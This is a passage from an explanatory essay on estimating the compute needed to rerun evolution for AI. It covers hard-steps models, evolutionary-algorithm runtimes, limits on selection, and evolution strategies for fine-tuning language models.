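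The reason is that each step has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, once the steps before it have happened. If λ is tiny, the chance hardly changes however long evolution has already waited. Every possible set of dates for the *n* steps within the habitable period *T* is then about equally likely, as if someone had dropped *n* points on a line at random. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). Difficulty affects only the probability that all the steps happen in time:

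$$P \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n\, T^n}{n!}$$

The last gap, the time left after intelligence evolves, should be shorter the more hard steps there were. With *n* hard steps, the chance that at least *L* remains is (1 − *L*/*T*)^*n*, where *T* is the total time available. If *T* is 5.5 billion years and *L* is 1.1 billion, the chance with seven hard steps is 21 percent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom cite from Hanson. With 20 steps it is about 1 percent, and with 100 it is two in ten billion.

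This is good evidence against a history in which evolution needed luck at every step. It also makes two hard steps very unlikely in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If there were seven hard steps in all, the last two would be that close together less than 1 percent of the time. But timing cannot show how hard any step was, so it puts no upper limit on the correction. A single step with a probability of 10^-1000 would leave the same kind of record as one with a probability of a tenth.

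The timing of evolution on Earth also can't show whether it was lucky to avoid a dead end. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over, and only a rare design can develop into a human brain. Most planets would get stuck, and the few that succeeded would show no unusual delay. A programmer with this problem could at least restart the failed runs, and would save most of the computing time they use if the failure could be detected early.

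### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that human evolution involved no hard steps, meaning steps that were very unlikely to happen. In this account, complex cells, animals and people each evolved fairly quickly once the environment was suitable, for example once it had enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues therefore describe humans as having arrived "on time". If this is right, much of the time before humans appeared was due to slow changes in the planet's environment. A programmer who supplied the right conditions from the start could avoid that delay and might not need to correct for luck.

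In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any particular step in evolution might have had to wait for a suitable environment. But he argues that this doesn't explain why the great changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time life has left on Earth. We would expect both patterns if evolution had to pass through several very improbable "hard steps". He also estimates that civilizations visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies, so something on the way to them must be very improbable. Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on old enough Earth-like planets. Hanson replies that the main barrier would then have to lie between present-day humanity and expansion into space.

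The even spacing is only moderate evidence, because there are just a few steps and people chose them knowing how evolution turned out. The time left is also uncertain; Mills and colleagues estimate 1.0 billion years, give or take half a billion. If the limit is the number of steps that would leave this much time in 21 percent of successes, it could be anywhere from about 5 to 15. The dispute continues, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) again considers the genetic code as a bottleneck, along with symbolic language. Of the two, only language would matter to a run that begins with nervous systems.

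### Putting a number on the luck

Ege Erdil raised this problem for Cotra's forecast in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He worried that an infinite universe could contain arbitrarily many planets where intelligence failed to evolve, so nobody could put an upper limit on the correction for luck. John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) replied that running many separate searches and picking the best is much less useful than running one search for many times longer.

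The hard-steps formula makes this reply precise. The probability of success grows as *T*^*n*, where *T* is the length of the run and *n* is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, doubling the length makes success 64 times as likely. Erdil combined the formula with Hanson's model of alien civilizations. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the model's middle scenario has one expanding civilization per 10^20 planets and about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Raising the probability from 10^-20 to near 1 takes a run 10^(20/*n*) times as long.

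| Hard steps | Times longer | Corrected evolution anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil's own example used ten steps. Ahuja and Schmidt report his conclusion as a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, though the correction for three steps would be nearly seven orders of magnitude.

Any of these figures could be too low. The formula works only while every step remains hard, but the calculation applies it to runs thousands or millions of times longer than Earth's history. If one step accounts for nearly all of the improbability, the others soon become easy as the run lengthens, and the run has to be almost 10^20 times longer. The timing of the steps cannot rule this out, because it doesn't show how hard each one was. A longer run also takes more serial time, which extra computers cannot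 reduce. But the 10^20 includes any luck needed before the first neurons or after the first humans, so it may greatly overstate the correction for a run that covers only the evolution of brains.

One commenter on Erdil's post suggested that evolution might equally have been unlucky, and guessed that there was a 10 percent chance the anchor should be multiplied by ten and a 10 percent chance it should be divided by ten. The reply was that the absence of aliens suggests good luck, unless the main barrier is still ahead of us, but that all of the luck could have been in the origin of life.

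Erdil also made a case for no correction. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, everything relevant to general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, while hard steps should be about 300 million years apart, so none of them falls within that period. This goes further than Shulman and Bostrom, who allow one hard step since the split from chimpanzees. Which view is right depends on when that step first became possible. If only an ape could have taken it, it came soon after it became possible and was probably not hard. But if any sufficiently clever animal could have taken it, it may have been possible for much longer, and it could have been extremely improbable.

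## How many generations selection needs, and how long they take

Even if evolution on Earth was not lucky, a genetic algorithm still has to run for some number of generations, which depends mostly on the fitness landscape. This is a map of every possible genome, where neighboring points are one mutation apart and the height of each point is the genome's fitness. A population under selection tends to move uphill. It makes steady progress if a path rises all the way to the goal, but it can stall for an extremely long time if the path crosses a valley or a wide plain.

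### One algorithm on several landscapes

Computer scientists have calculated precise running times for a simple relative of the genetic algorithm, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has a population of one. The algorithm starts with a random string of *n* bits and makes a copy in which each bit flips with probability 1/*n*. The copy replaces the original if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats. Theorists measure the running time in evaluations, as *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) explains. This algorithm evaluates one copy per generation, so the number of evaluations is also the number of generations.

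Suppose the fitness function gives a point for every correct bit. If *s* bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one particular wrong bit and nothing else is at least 1/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. Any of the *s* wrong bits will do, so the chance of an improvement is at least *s*/(*en*), and the average wait for one is at most *en*/*s*. Adding up the waits from *n* wrong bits down to one gives

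$$en\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \approx en \ln n$$

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) contains a short proof that starts from the same chance of improvement. For *n* = 1,000, *en* ln *n* is about 18,800. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) subtracts about 1.89*n*, which lowers the figure to 16,900. That is very few compared with the 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible strings.

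Now suppose the algorithm reaches a fitness valley, where all but *k* of the *n* bits are right and correcting only some of the remaining *k* lowers the score. The algorithm rejects every partial correction, so all *k* bits have to flip in the same copy while the others stay as they are. The chance of that is about 1/(*en^k*), so the average wait is about *en^k* evaluations.

If only the complete answer gets any credit, all wrong strings score the same. The algorithm then searches at random and needs about 2^*n* evaluations to find a string of *n* bits, which is no better than guessing.

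| What the fitness function rewards | Expected evaluations | For *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit | *en* ln *n* | 1.7 × 10^4 |
| The same, but the last 2 bits must change together | *en*^2 | 2.7 × 10^6 |
| The same, but the last 3 bits must change together | *en*^3 | 2.7 × 10^9 |
| The same, but the last 10 bits must change together | *en*^10 | 2.7 × 10^30 |
| Only the complete answer | 2^*n* | 10^301 |

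For comparison, the made-up agent used earlier to illustrate the compute formula took 2 × 10^7 FLOP to test. At that rate, the 10^41 FLOP of the evolution anchor would be enough for 5 × 10^33 evaluations, with which the algorithm could cross a valley up to 11 bits wide.

A small plain is much easier to cross than a valley. If partial corrections to the last ten bits don't change the score, the algorithm accepts them and drifts among the 1,024 possible combinations of those bits. It then finds the right one after roughly 300,000 evaluations instead of 10^30.

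Adjusting the algorithm matters far less than any of this. About 37 percent of the copies are identical to the original, and skipping them cuts the evaluations from 16,900 to about 10,700. A poorly chosen mutation rate can have a larger effect. *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) describes a 1999 analysis which found that if an average of *c* bits flip per copy, the time to get every bit right is about (*e^c*/*c*) *n* ln *n*. An average of one flip per copy is the best rate, and an average of five would take about 11 times as long.

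### How much information selection can store

Geneticists have also approached the number of generations by considering how much information about what works selection can add to a genome per generation, which may be limited. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom only two reproduce. Selection has reduced the possibilities by a factor of eight, or three bits, which the essay treats as the speed limit on evolution.

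In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early calculation of how fast a population gains genetic information through natural selection. He found that the rate is proportional to the fitness the population loses while a better gene is replacing a worse one. His theoretical value for that loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10^8 bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. This total covers their whole bodies, not just their brains, and is less than 2 percent of what the human genome can hold.

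The physicist David MacKay compared reproduction with and without sex. In his model, fitness is the number of correct bits in a genome of *G* bits, and the fitter half of each generation survives. If all variation comes from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, as crossover does in a genetic algorithm, and can raise the gain to the order of √*G* bits per generation.

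The square root comes from the spread of scores. The scores of random genomes of *G* bits have a standard deviation of √*G*/2, and the better half average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. One round of selection therefore gains about 0.4√*G* correct bits, or 13 bits for a genome of 1,000. Shuffling the survivors' genes then restores most of the spread for the next round. A population selected this way would get all 1,000 bits right in about 60 to 80 generations, whereas the one-parent algorithm takes 16,900. But a population of a few hundred would still need tens of thousands of evaluations, so sex reduces the number of generations here without reducing the total work.

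Accumulating Kimura's 10^8 bits would take 3 × 10^8 generations at his own rate, and 10^8 at one bit per generation. With sexual reproduction and MacKay's assumptions, about 25,000 generations might be enough. But those assumptions exclude most of what makes evolution difficult. They treat every bit as contributing separately to fitness, so there are no fitness valleys to cross, and they require a population large enough not to lose good variants by chance. If several genes work only in combination, recombination breaks up good combinations as well as creating them.

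Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, compared with what would happen by chance. If selection fully determines *n* letters of DNA, it has stored 2*n* bits, because each letter is one of four. In one generation, the information about the make-up of the population can grow by at most

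$$\Delta D \le k N C$$

where *N* is the size of the population and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects the choice of both parents. *C* measures how unequally the members reproduce. If the better half of the population leaves all the offspring, *C* is 1 bit, so a population of 1,000 could gain up to 1,000 bits per generation without sex and 2,000 with it.

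This is far more than Kimura's limit because Kimura's calculation left out chance. Suppose one member of a population of 100 carries a better gene. By luck alone, its gene has a 1 percent chance of eventually taking over. If only that member reproduces, its gene is certain to take over, which stores log2(100), or 6.6 bits. *C* for that generation is also 6.6 bits, so the gain is one bit per unit of *C*. A slight advantage acting over many generations stores less information, but its total *C* is much smaller, so it can yield up to *N* bits per unit of *C*. With strong selection, most of *C* comes from making the gene spread quickly, and that speed doesn't affect whether the gene finally takes over.

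Weak selection can keep a lot of information in a genome for the same reason. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms whose genomes had 1,000 sites, with a good and a bad variant at each site. Selection at each site was so weak that only about two-thirds of the variants were good, compared with half by chance. Together, the sites still held 88 bits of information, and keeping it there required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

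In a genetic algorithm, *N* is the number of evaluations in a generation, so the gain per evaluation is at most *kC*. Keeping the better half therefore stores at most two bits per evaluation, and 10^8 bits would take at least 5 × 10^7 evaluations. This minimum is very low compared with the roughly 10^21 nematodes alive at any moment. Choosing parents more strictly raises *C* only slowly, to about 10 bits when only the best one in a thousand is kept. Hledík and colleagues also note that selection beyond a certain strength slows long-run progress because the population loses its variety.

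The limit is also only a maximum. If only the complete answer improves fitness, all the wrong candidates reproduce equally, *C* is zero, and selection stores nothing until a candidate finds the answer by chance.

### How long it takes to find something new

Biologists have had the same argument about landscapes when explaining how evolution had enough time. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) respond to the objection that a complex organism would need an impossible number of mutations. They compare evolution to guessing a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*. Guessing the whole word afresh each time takes about *K^L* rounds. But if the guesser learns after each round which letters are right and keeps them, it takes only about *K* ln *L* rounds.

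In Wilf and Ewens's example, the word has 20,000 letters, one for each gene, drawn from an alphabet of 40 letters. There are about 10^32,041 possible words, but the guesser needs only about 390 rounds. (Wilf and Ewens print the number of words as 10^34,040, but this error does not affect their argument.)

The proof is sound, but it assumes the easiest landscape, in which every letter counts separately and the guesser never loses a correct one. In their example, Wilf and Ewens chose 40 because they estimated that a population with a million births gets 250 new mutations per gene per year, of which one in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene therefore gets one improvement every 40 years, and a round lasts a year. Under these generous assumptions, the population would replace all 20,000 genes with better ones in about four centuries. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that chance eliminates many good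 mutations, which would slow this down, and the model also leaves out the time a mutation takes to spread.

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) reach a much more pessimistic result because they assume a mostly flat fitness landscape. A population has to discover a gene with a new function, and the gene works only if its letters match a target sequence closely enough. All sequences that don't match closely enough have the same fitness, so the population drifts until it happens to find one that does.

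Drift usually moves the sequence away from the target. If a share *w* of the letters is wrong, a random mutation hits a wrong letter with probability *w* and corrects it one time in three, since DNA has four letters. It spoils a correct letter with probability 1 − *w*. The two effects balance when *w*/3 = 1 − *w*, or *w* = 3/4, so a drifting sequence ends up matching the target at about a quarter of its positions, like any random sequence. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if the function requires a closer match than that, the average time to find it grows exponentially with the length of the gene, so each extra letter multiplies the time. If a quarter is enough, the time grows only polynomially, like a fixed power of the length.

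If a gene has 1,000 letters and at least half must match a target, only about one random sequence in 10^64 qualifies. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations. Even if there had always been as many bacteria as there are today, and each one had tried a new random sequence, the chance of finding a match would have been less than one in 10^19. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of independent searches doesn't solve the problem if they start far from the target. Recombination doesn't solve it either, because it speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

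They suggest that evolution avoids the problem by "regeneration". Some process, such as accidental gene duplication, repeatedly produces starting sequences a few mutations from the target. Most searches drift away from the target, but one eventually succeeds, and the time is then polynomial.

Polynomial time can still be very long. If a sequence of 1,000 letters is three mutations from the target, the chance that the next three mutations are the right ones, in any order, is

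$$\frac{3}{3000} \times \frac{2}{3000} \times \frac{1}{3000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

which means about five billion fresh starts on average. From ten mutations away it would take about 10^28.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) harshly criticizes this work. He points out that mathematicians can construct fitness landscapes with any search time they like, so only evidence can show which kind exists in nature. He cites experiments in which bacteria and simulated organisms evolved complicated new functions within a few thousand generations, and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. He calls the regeneration result a tautology because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed.

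This criticism seems largely right about biology. The result is more useful to programmers, because they choose the fitness function and need to know that more computers will not make up for a flat fitness landscape, where partial solutions earn no reward. In the Avida system, for example, programs evolved a complicated logical operation when simpler operations also earned rewards, but never when only the complicated one did.

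In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to define in general what evolution can achieve. He treated an organism as a rule that maps each situation to a response, and measured its fitness by how often the response is ideal. A class of rules is "evolvable" if a population can get close to any ideal rule in the class with polynomial numbers of generations, organisms and experiences per life. Valiant proved that simple rules such as "respond only if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable, at least when each condition is present at random half the time.

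He also showed that it fails for parity, where the right response depends on whether an odd number of conditions in a particular set are present. An organism that uses the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if its set is wrong by only one condition, so all the wrong sets have the same fitness. With 1,000 conditions, there are 2^1000 possible sets. Simple algebra can nevertheless recover the right one from little more than 1,000 examples.

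These results don't show how many generations intelligence would take to evolve. Estimating that requires knowing how much of a genome must be right before a brain can think, and how many of the changes must happen together. The wide range of possible answers is still a reason to distrust any estimate based only on the size of the search.

### Time that extra computers cannot save

A run's serial time, which extra computers cannot reduce, is the number of generations multiplied by the average time each takes. If our ancestors averaged one generation a year over the 600 million years since nervous systems appeared, there have been 6 × 10^8 generations. At one second per generation, a run of that length would take 19 years. If each generation's test simulates one day of life at a thousand times real speed, it takes 86 seconds, and the run would take about 1,600 years.

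Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate a billion years of evolution within a year, but they considered only the total amount. If each generation lives for a simulated year, the program has about 0.03 seconds to simulate a life. A simulation that updates its neurons 1,000 times per simulated second has to perform 3 × 10^10 successive updates in that time, or 10^12 per second. Processors run at a few billion cycles per second, and an update takes at least one cycle and usually many more. At this level of detail, the simulation therefore can't finish within a year, however many processors it uses. Clock speeds have also risen little since the mid-2000s. Most of the growth in computing has come from doing more operations at once, which reduces the time needed for successive updates much less than the time needed for the total work.

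Larger populations can reduce the number of generations, especially when the delay comes from waiting for a rare mutation. The one-parent algorithm needs about 2.7 million generations to cross a two-bit valley at *n* = 1,000. If it tested a million copies per generation, it would need about three generations.

Populations help much less when the path consists of many small steps. Suppose the algorithm tests 1,000 copies per generation on the landscape that rewards every correct bit, and keeps the best. About 500 bits are wrong at the start, and even the most heavily mutated copy usually has only five or six flipped bits, so the run takes at least 80 generations. It would take only 17 if the 16,900 evaluations could be divided equally among the copies, so the extra copies are mostly wasted.

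A larger population also takes longer to adopt an improvement. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by a fraction *s* spreads through a population of *N* in about (2 ln *N*)/*s* generations. With an advantage of 1 percent and a population of a million, that is about 2,800 generations. A programmer can speed this up by making more copies of the best candidates, but the population then loses variety sooner.

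Shorter lifetimes reduce serial time in direct proportion, but they also change what the algorithm selects for. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the shorter an animal's expected life, the less time it has to benefit from an improved ability to learn. Agents tested for one second will evolve good reflexes before good memory. The programmer could start with short tests and lengthen them as the agents improve, but the long tests would still take most of the time. If 90 percent of the 6 × 10^8 generations took one second each and the rest took 86 seconds each, the run would last about 180 years, with more than 160 of them spent on the longer tests.

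The programmer can also let new candidates start before the whole previous generation has finished. In asynchronous selection, the program produces a new candidate whenever a processor becomes free, using the scores it has so far. This helps when some tests take much longer than others. If most take one second but the slowest takes ten, the other processors no longer wait nine seconds for it. The method tends to favor candidates whose tests end quickly, because they can reproduce sooner, so an agent that thinks slowly but carefully may lose to a hasty one. Tests along a single line of descent must also still run one after another. If the final agent's line contains 6 × 10^8 ancestors, and the program tests each for one second before copying it, those tests take 19 years.

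## How much of evolution's work engineers could avoid

To rerun evolution with the compute used to train Grok 4, engineers would have to cut the evolution anchor by a little over 14 orders of magnitude. That may be possible, because most natural selection had little to do with intelligence.

### Waste that an engineer could remove

The most obvious step engineers could skip is the evolution of cells. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of the selection in Earth's history. But Cotra's count already leaves out molecular evolution, so subtracting it from 10^41 would count the saving twice.

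Selection for other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites, continued after neurons appeared. A better brain can also need more food or take longer to mature, so a more intelligent animal may leave no more offspring than a less intelligent one. A programmer who scores agents only on intelligence can make its reproductive advantage much larger. Suppose a mutation that improves intelligence leads to 0.1 percent more offspring. In a population of a million, it takes about 28,000 generations to spread. With an advantage of 10 percent, it takes about 280. The chance that the mutation survives while it is still rare also rises, from about 0.2 percent to about 18 percent. In this example, the wait for a mutation that survives and the time it takes to spread both shrink roughly a hundredfold.

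Early death also weakens selection for learning, and accidents make fitness a poor measure of ability. Cotra points out that the fitness signal in nature was often very noisy and engineers could design cleaner tests. If luck makes the number of offspring vary by about as much as its average, it takes on the order of 10,000 lives to tell a 1 percent advantage from chance. A programmer can prevent pointless accidents and give every candidate the same test, so that none does better just because its test was easier. But longer lives take more computation, which reduces the benefit.

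Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Screening them out would save little computation, because the total counts only neural computation and an embryo that dies before it has a working brain adds almost none. Shulman and Bostrom point out a related but more important inefficiency, which is that natural selection makes no use of statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. A search that learned which kinds of change tend to help could try those first.

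The largest saving in computation might come from smaller populations. Cotra thinks natural populations were far too large for an efficient search, because their size depended on what an ecological niche could support. Her estimate assumes 10^21 animals alive at a time. If a billion would have worked as well, the total falls from 10^41 to 10^29 FLOP. But when progress depends on a rare combination of mutations, evolution has to test about as many animals either way, so a population a trillion times smaller would take about a trillion times longer. Most of the 10^21 animals were not our ancestors, but some were the prey, predators and rivals our ancestors faced. The non-ancestral lineages were also separate chances to evolve intelligence, so leaving them out could make a run more likely to fail.

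Finally, evolution can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse. A programmer who notices this can adjust the search, or add easier tests that lead towards the next improvement. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, discussed this approach in 2008. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argued that people could repeat evolution's progress much faster and with much less computation, even though matching evolution's full computation was far out of reach. He thought basing fitness on a smooth series of pure intelligence tests was promising.

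Such tests would remove most selection for other traits. Giving credit for small improvements could matter even more, because a search that rewards only the complete answer is no better than guessing. But someone has to write the tests without knowing what the intermediate stages of intelligence look like. Agents may also evolve to pass the tests without becoming generally intelligent, much as Axelrod's first strategies evolved to exploit eight particular opponents.

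### How large the saving could be

Shulman and Bostrom expect such shortcuts to save many orders of magnitude, but they admit they have no good basis for estimating how many. They write that the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, "for aught we know". These figures have very different consequences when applied to the evolution anchor.

| Saving (orders of magnitude) | FLOP remaining | Compared with Grok 4's training run |
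|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^36 | 2 billion times larger |
| 10 | 10^31 | 20,000 times larger |
| 25 | 10^16 | 50 billion times smaller |

A desktop computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s would perform 10^16 FLOP in under three hours. Nobody has evolved human-level intelligence on a desktop computer, so if the evolution anchor is about right, either the available saving is much smaller than 25 orders of magnitude or nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Reducing the highest estimate in the neuron table, 4 × 10^51 FLOP, by 25 orders of magnitude would still leave a computation about the size of Grok 4's training run. Shulman and Bostrom thought the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need a saving of up to 30 orders of magnitude.

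The savings also overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total. For example, a cleaner fitness test is one reason a smaller population might be enough.

### Advantages that evolution already had

A programmer who skips the early stages of evolution may also lose something useful. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's forecast. Lin argues that rerunning evolution requires a space of brain architectures like the one evolution searched, as well as an environment and a way to connect brains to it. Ahuja and Schmidt list this as a reason to raise the evolution anchor by an unknown amount.

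In many experiments, the programmer fixes the layout of a neural network and evolves only the strengths of its connections. Natural evolution also varied the types of neuron, the chemical signals between them, and the rules by which they grow, connect and learn. If the programmer's space of designs leaves out something that intelligence needs, the search will fail however long it runs. A larger space is more likely to contain a solution, but it also contains more useless designs. Where fitness gives no guidance, each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of designs to search.

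Eric Baum thought that before nervous systems existed, evolution had already organised the genome in a way that helps the search. He estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That is far too few to search the possible genomes by brute force, since even 10^40 guesses are only enough to try every combination of about 133 bits.

The way a genome encodes a brain can greatly affect how long evolution takes. Suppose that enlarging a brain region requires ten changes, which are harmful unless they happen together. The one-parent algorithm with 1,000 bits would need about 3 × 10^30 evaluations to make them. If one bit instead controls how long the region keeps growing, the algorithm would need about 2,700 for the same improvement. The better encoding saves 27 orders of magnitude, more than Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure. Skipping the evolution of cells could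 therefore add more computation than it saves, unless the programmer can supply an encoding about as good as the one nature had by the time cells had evolved.

### A small genome that grows a large brain

Cotra's genome anchor is based on the possibility that engineers could find such an encoding. Evolution searched among small genomes that grow into large brains, a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains. The anchor assumes that engineers could do something similar, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which is 7.5 × 10^8 (750 megabytes). Cotra estimated that an ordinary neural network able to transform the world would need about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 400,000 times as many.

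The system would still perform 10^16 FLOP/s when running, ten times Cotra's estimate for a human brain. She assumed each trial would simulate about five years, because the abilities evolution selected for may take years to show their value. Her median total of 3 × 10^33 FLOP therefore corresponds to roughly two billion trials, or two to three per parameter. This total is more than seven orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

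Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a system soon. Each parameter in an ordinary network takes part in 1 to 100 operations per step, but in such a system it would take part in millions. Designing one might require understanding how the genome directs the growth of a brain. She also reasoned that if compact designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save computation. It is unclear whether gradient descent could search a space of such designs. A genetic algorithm could, but the estimate of two or three trials per parameter comes from networks trained by gradient descent, so a genetic algorithm might need far more trials.

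She suggested testing the idea on a mouse-sized system that learns new video games. Mice have a genome about as large as ours, so if the idea were right, such a system should have been cheap to train. Assuming a simulated hour per trial, she estimated the cost at $2.25 million, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network. No such system existed in 2020, despite various attempts, and she took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. Language models can now learn some new tasks from a few examples, but they are ordinary networks, and many have far more parameters than the genome has bytes.

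The genome's 750 megabytes also aren't the full set of instructions for a brain, because they don't include the cell machinery needed to read them. But much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the part that matters could be much smaller.

### What a score reveals and what a gradient reveals

The shortcut AI developers use is gradient descent. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would give the evolution anchor a weight of 3 percent, instead of Cotra's 10, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Evolution strategies, a close relative of genetic algorithms, let us calculate part of this inefficiency.

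An evolution strategy starts with a list of numbers θ, such as the connection strengths of a network. It makes *N* copies, adds a random change to each one, and tests them. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\theta + \sigma v_i)\, v_i$$

Here *v_i* is the random change to copy *i*, σ sets the size of the changes, *f* is the score, and α sets the step size. Each test returns a single number, however many parameters the network has, and doesn't show which changes were responsible for it. Gradient descent calculates the effect of each parameter, using only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

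Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate how much accuracy the strategy loses. They assume that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the parameters, and that the strategy tests each random change together with its exact opposite. If *g* is the true gradient and *ĝ* the estimate from *N* such pairs, the average squared error for a network with *d* parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert g \rVert^2$$

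A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million parameters. With 524,288 pairs, or just over a million tests, the squared error is 32 times the squared length of the gradient, so the error is more than five times as long as the gradient.

Such a poor estimate can still be useful because the errors partly cancel out over many steps, but the strategy has to take smaller steps. If the score curves equally in all directions, each step makes less progress than a step along the exact gradient by a factor of 1 + (*d* + 1)/*N*, where *d* is the number of parameters. To keep that factor below two, *N* has to be about as large as *d*.

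The number of parameters matters less if most changes to them don't affect the score. Suppose the score depends on only *k* independent combinations of parameters, a number researchers call the effective or intrinsic dimension of the problem. Errors in the other directions don't affect the score, so *k* replaces *d* in both formulas. With 30 pairs and *k* = 100, each step makes about a quarter of the progress of an exact step, even in a network with a billion parameters. If all billion mattered equally, it would make about a thirty-millionth.

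### From video games to language models

Evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Reinforcement learning usually lacks an exact gradient, because the program cannot calculate how the environment would have responded to different actions. Like evolution strategies, it therefore relies on trial and error, but it usually varies the program's actions instead of its parameters.

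In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. Their method taught a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes using 1,440 processor cores. It needed more experience than reinforcement learning but was easy to divide among many computers because they only had to exchange scores.

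*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2017) used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks with more than four million parameters by copying the best ones and adding random noise. These networks played several Atari games at least as well as networks trained with the gradient-based methods of the time. But on some games even random search beat those methods, so good results there may not have required much evolution.

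Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had already learned from large amounts of text, and fine-tuning trained them further. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers compared the strategy with PPO and GRPO, two standard forms of reinforcement learning, and allowed each method the same number of test answers. The evolution strategy was more accurate on every model, and usually needed less than a fifth as many answers to match reinforcement learning. On the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, it reached 14.4 percent accuracy, compared with 0.3 percent for both PPO and GRPO.

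Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers. GRPO sometimes made the model produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't do this even without the penalty, and its results varied much less from run to run. They suggest that it is steadier because it makes one random change to the model for a whole answer, while reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word.

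Each step used only 30 altered copies, even though the models had billions of parameters. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the effective dimension of fine-tuning may be low, but they did not test this.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that makes much larger populations practical. It builds the random change to each layer from two short lists of numbers, so a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training large models about a hundred times faster than with an ordinary evolution strategy. Kaya and Hashemi found that the shortcut adds 0.098 percent to the squared error for a layer of this size. They then developed LOO-ROLL, which tests each random change once, instead of also testing its opposite, and compares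 each score with the average of the others.

| Experiment | Parameters | Size of search | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, Countdown | 0.5 to 8 billion | 30 copies per step | PPO and GRPO | Average gain of 36.4%, against 17.9% for PPO and 21.4% for GRPO |
| Sarkar and colleagues, Countdown | 1.5 billion | 1,024 answers at once | GRPO, 64 at once | 35% correct, against 23% |
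| Sarkar and colleagues, school mathematics | 7 billion | 8,192 answers at once | GRPO, 256 at once | Higher accuracy than GRPO |
| Sarkar and colleagues, competition mathematics | 14 billion | 32 processors for 12 hours | The untuned model only | From 13% to 30% on one 2024 contest, and from 11% to 13% on another in 2025 |
| Kaya and Hashemi, school mathematics | 1.7, 8 and 14 billion | Same running time for both methods | EGGROLL only | 2.9, 14.1 and 7.9 percentage points higher |

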